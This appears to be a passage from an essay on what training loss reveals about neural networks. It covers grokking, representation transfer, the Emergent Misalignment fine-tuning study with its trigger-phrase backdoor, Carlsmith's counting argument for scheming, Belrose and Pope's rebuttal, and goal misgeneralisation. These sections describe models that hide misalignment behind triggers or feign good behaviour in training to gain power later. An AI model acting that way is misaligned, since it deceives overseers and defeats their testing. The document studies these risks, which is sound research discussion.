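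Nanda and colleagues later examined the weights of a network that had learned addition modulo 113. The network represented each number as an angle on a circle and combined the angles using trigonometric identities to get the sum. It developed this method gradually, while its training accuracy was already perfect. Accuracy on unseen problems jumped only late in training, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

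Training accuracy therefore did not reveal that the model had completely changed its method. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it helped to select the general method, a circular calculation that could fit the data with smaller weights than a store of separate answers. The training loss alone has no such penalty.

Grokking shows that a network can replace memorised answers with a rule, but not every network will necessarily do so. The earlier experiments on numerical stability showed that rounding errors can stop the process.

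### Equal loss and unequal transfer

Two language models can also give almost the same predictions but differ in how useful their internal representations are for other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate. Most of their models learned to fill in a hidden token from the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token.

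In one experiment, a random grammar generated the text, and the lowest possible loss was 3.196. After training, the researchers froze each model's weights and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation of a sentence. The classifier had to identify the grammatical category used at a certain point in the sentence's structure. The table gives its accuracy for two such points.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
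|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to impair transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| "Lookup table" | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The "lookup table", which had the lowest possible loss but the worst transfer, was a hypothetical model rather than a trained network. Liu and colleagues gave the classifier the true probabilities of the hidden tokens, as if a model's internal representation contained nothing else.

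Larger models also transferred better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar data. Further training kept improving transfer after the loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of training. Each update uses a small sample of text, and because the next example is never fully predictable, the updates keep moving the weights even at the lowest possible loss. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this movement carries the weights towards flatter regions, where small changes in the weights affect the loss less. Flatter models transferred better in their experiments. On a third task, the ordinarily trained model scored 55.7% and the impaired one 50.2%. The impaired model's solution was more than twice as sharp by their measure.

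These models would fill in text from the source almost identically. Their differences would appear when developers trained them further or used their representations for something else.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can leave behaviour on new kinds of input just as undetermined. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The training data included nothing about ethics, politics or AI. Afterwards, the model gave answers the researchers judged misaligned to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave harmful advice. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

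A control experiment kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear. The answers the model learned to predict were the same in both datasets, so they can't explain the difference on their own. A plausible explanation is that covertly giving users harmful code fits a generally malicious character, whereas providing it for a class fits a helpful one.

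In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers mostly when that phrase was present. Someone who tested it without the phrase could easily have concluded that the fine-tuning had done no harm.

The loss on the coding data measured how well the model predicted code, not how it would answer a question about its wishes for humanity. The two kinds of behaviour turned out to be connected through what the model had learned earlier.

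### The counting argument

If many models fit the training data, and only a few of them have the goals their developers intended, perhaps training will probably produce one of the others. The best-known version of this argument concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets it out in detail. Its steps are roughly these:

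1. Training has produced a capable model that pursues goals and understands that it is in training.
2. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
3. A scheming model can have almost any long-term goal, because getting high reward now helps it to pursue that goal later.
4. More of the goals compatible with high reward therefore belong to schemers than to other models.
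5. Other things being equal, training is more likely to produce the more numerous kind.

A broader version of the argument does not involve deception. Many goals would produce the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, just as sorting and reversing give the same output on descending digits. So a trained model probably has one of the unintended goals.

Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version of the counting argument, which doesn't rely on an exact count. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training makes it unlikely. Carlsmith's subjective probability of scheming was about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat above human level, trained by ordinary methods on varied, long and realistic tasks.

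The argument depends heavily on its first step, that the model has long-term goals. A low prediction loss does not establish this, so the argument applies more naturally to systems that have also had reinforcement learning on long tasks than to base models.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the fifth step. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. A network that generalises has to give specific answers to new inputs, while one that overfits can answer them in almost any way. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the same reasoning training should produce a network that overfits.

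One example is a network trained on 992 problems of adding two four-digit numbers. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all 992 problems right. Almost none of them get even half of the other problems right, yet the trained network generalised to new problems.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. The researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded failure on other data, and found networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on a test with two possible answers. Ordinary training started from the same kind of network and passed close to many of these bad solutions, but reached 98.5% on the test.

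Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability if nothing favours one over another. Training does not draw functions at random with equal probability, so the number of functions of each kind is weak evidence of which kind training will produce. They put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

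### What to count

In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope should not have counted functions, because that leaves out how many ways a network can implement each one. Counting algorithms or settings of the weights instead can remove the prediction of universal overfitting.

A commenter illustrated this with a network that stores one megabyte, or 8 million bits. Suppose a lookup table of the training data takes up half of that. The other 4 million bits can have any values, so $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ networks contain the table. If a general rule takes only 1,000 bytes, 7,992,000 bits are free, and networks that implement the rule outnumber those that contain the table by a factor of $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$. This way of counting favours whatever has a short description, which would explain why networks generalise.

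The training loss doesn't settle which goals are more likely. One commenter argued that a short specification might leave the goal to chance, and that nearly all goals chosen by chance would be bad. Another asked what counting the possible goals adds once simplicity determines their probabilities. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but the data still show the bias is close to 0.6.

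Belrose and Pope deny that description length is the right measure for neural networks. Hubinger replied that it was only a simple framework for reasoning, and acknowledged that there was no conclusive proof that deception is likely.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each method seems fair, but "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method. The share of AI goals that are dangerous likewise depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

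A critic replied that goals friendly to humans would be a tiny share of possible goals on almost any natural way of dividing them up. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an example from biology. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution often produces legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but holds that this evidence is weaker the less the counting reflects how training works.

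### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that a guess based on how many options there are of each kind can be reasonable even if similar guesses have failed. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, it is sensible to guess that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he once played golf in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses should not change that guess much.

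The evidence from overfitting is relevant to scheming only if we can identify a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity could count for or against schemers, because a schemer's goal might be simpler but scheming requires extra reasoning about when to cooperate. Belrose and Pope suggest that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, which would count against a sudden betrayal. Carlsmith replies that a schemer is consistent in one sense, because it pursues the same goal during and after training.

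Other critics argued that networks generalise partly because researchers spent years finding methods that avoid overfitting. On this view, the success of those methods doesn't show that equally good methods for shaping goals already exist.

The parody refutes a strict count in which every function that fits the data is equally likely. It is a much weaker objection to the hazy version, which only gives a reason for caution while the effect of training on goals is unknown, and so can't support a precise or very high probability.

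### What good generalisation shows about goals

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an AI player to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the player still ran to the right and often ignored it. It could still avoid obstacles in new levels, so its skills had generalised, but it had learned a different target from the one the researchers intended.

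Tests on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed this. Good performance on those levels was evidence that the agent had not just memorised particular levels, but it was no evidence that the agent had learned to collect the coin rather than to run to the right.

The problem largely disappeared when the researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of the training levels. Many strange rules could have fitted those levels too, but the network learned the intended one. This supports Belrose and Pope's optimism about how networks generalise. However, to fix the problem, the researchers had to notice that the two targets coincided and create levels in which they did not.

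Language models provide similar evidence on a larger scale. After instruction training mostly in English, they also follow instructions in other languages. Training therefore often produces the intended generalisation, even well outside the training data.

Scheming is harder to rule out with varied training data, because a capable schemer that could recognise tests would behave as intended in every level its developers built, just as a well-intentioned model would. Good generalisation shows that a model has learned something that extends beyond its training examples, but it doesn't show what the model's goals are. To learn about those, researchers would need situations in which different goals lead to different behaviour, or a way to examine the model's internal workings.

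Belrose and Pope question whether a network has a hidden goal at all. They see a goal as a convenient summary of patterns in behaviour, and they think a network is unlikely to store one in a separate place that could hold any goal. Carlsmith thinks this neglects cases in which an explicit aim explains behaviour, as when someone books a flight because they want to go to New York. Even if goals are summaries, behaviour in training doesn't determine behaviour in every new situation, as the coin example shows.

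### Whether prediction training makes a model merely a predictor

A base language model outputs only predictions of the next token, but it may contain more than word statistics. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Its internal activity encoded the state of the board, and when they altered that encoding, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The network had learned to track the position because that helped it predict the moves.

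A predictor's output may still amount to goal-directed behaviour. Much human writing records people pursuing goals, such as winning an argument or fixing a program. Belrose and Pope note that if a model fits such data well, the text it generates can usefully be described as pursuing similar goals. When a program carries out the actions described in that text, the results are the same whether or not one calls the model a predictor.

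Gradient descent lowers the loss, but the resulting network need not represent the loss or aim to reduce it. The phrase can therefore also mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting that the model wants to predict well. People often compare training with evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced humans who use contraception. Making the world more predictable also wouldn't lower a model's loss in ordinary pretraining, because the training text is already written and the model's output can't change it.

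Further training can also change how a model behaves, as the fine-tuning on insecure code did.

### Whether a perfect fit would be a lookup table

A lookup table stores an answer for each training input and gives none for any other input. A model could fit its training data perfectly by using such a table, but it could also calculate the answers, which is how the network that learned addition modulo 113 got every training problem right.

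In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network stores arbitrary details separately, like entries in a table. They used the same kind of star-shaped graph that models had failed on in the earlier experiments.

This time the graph was fixed and had up to 50,000 nodes. The models memorised its connections during training rather than receiving them in the prompt. For 75% of the paths, they also learned to give the first step when told the final node. They were then tested on the remaining paths, which they had seen only as separate connections. Accuracy reached 100% in some settings.

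Nodes on the same path had ended up with similar embeddings, so to find the first step, a model only had to pick the neighbour of the start node whose embedding was most like the goal's. If the models had stored the connections as a table, they would have had to learn to chain up to ten lookups with no training on the steps in between. The similar embeddings appeared even in models trained only on single connections.

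The usual explanations for such structure did not apply. The networks were large enough to store a table, and small versions learned one when their embeddings were frozen. On tiny graphs, gradient descent could find the table in two steps but took about 100 to find the geometric arrangement. The arrangement was not always more compact than the table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute part of the effect to gradient descent's tendency to emphasise the broadest patterns of connection in a graph, but they leave the full explanation for transformers open.

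Geometric storage is less precise than a table and may lead a model to link unrelated items. So far the evidence for this kind of reasoning comes from artificial graphs, and results on similar tasks in natural language have been mixed.
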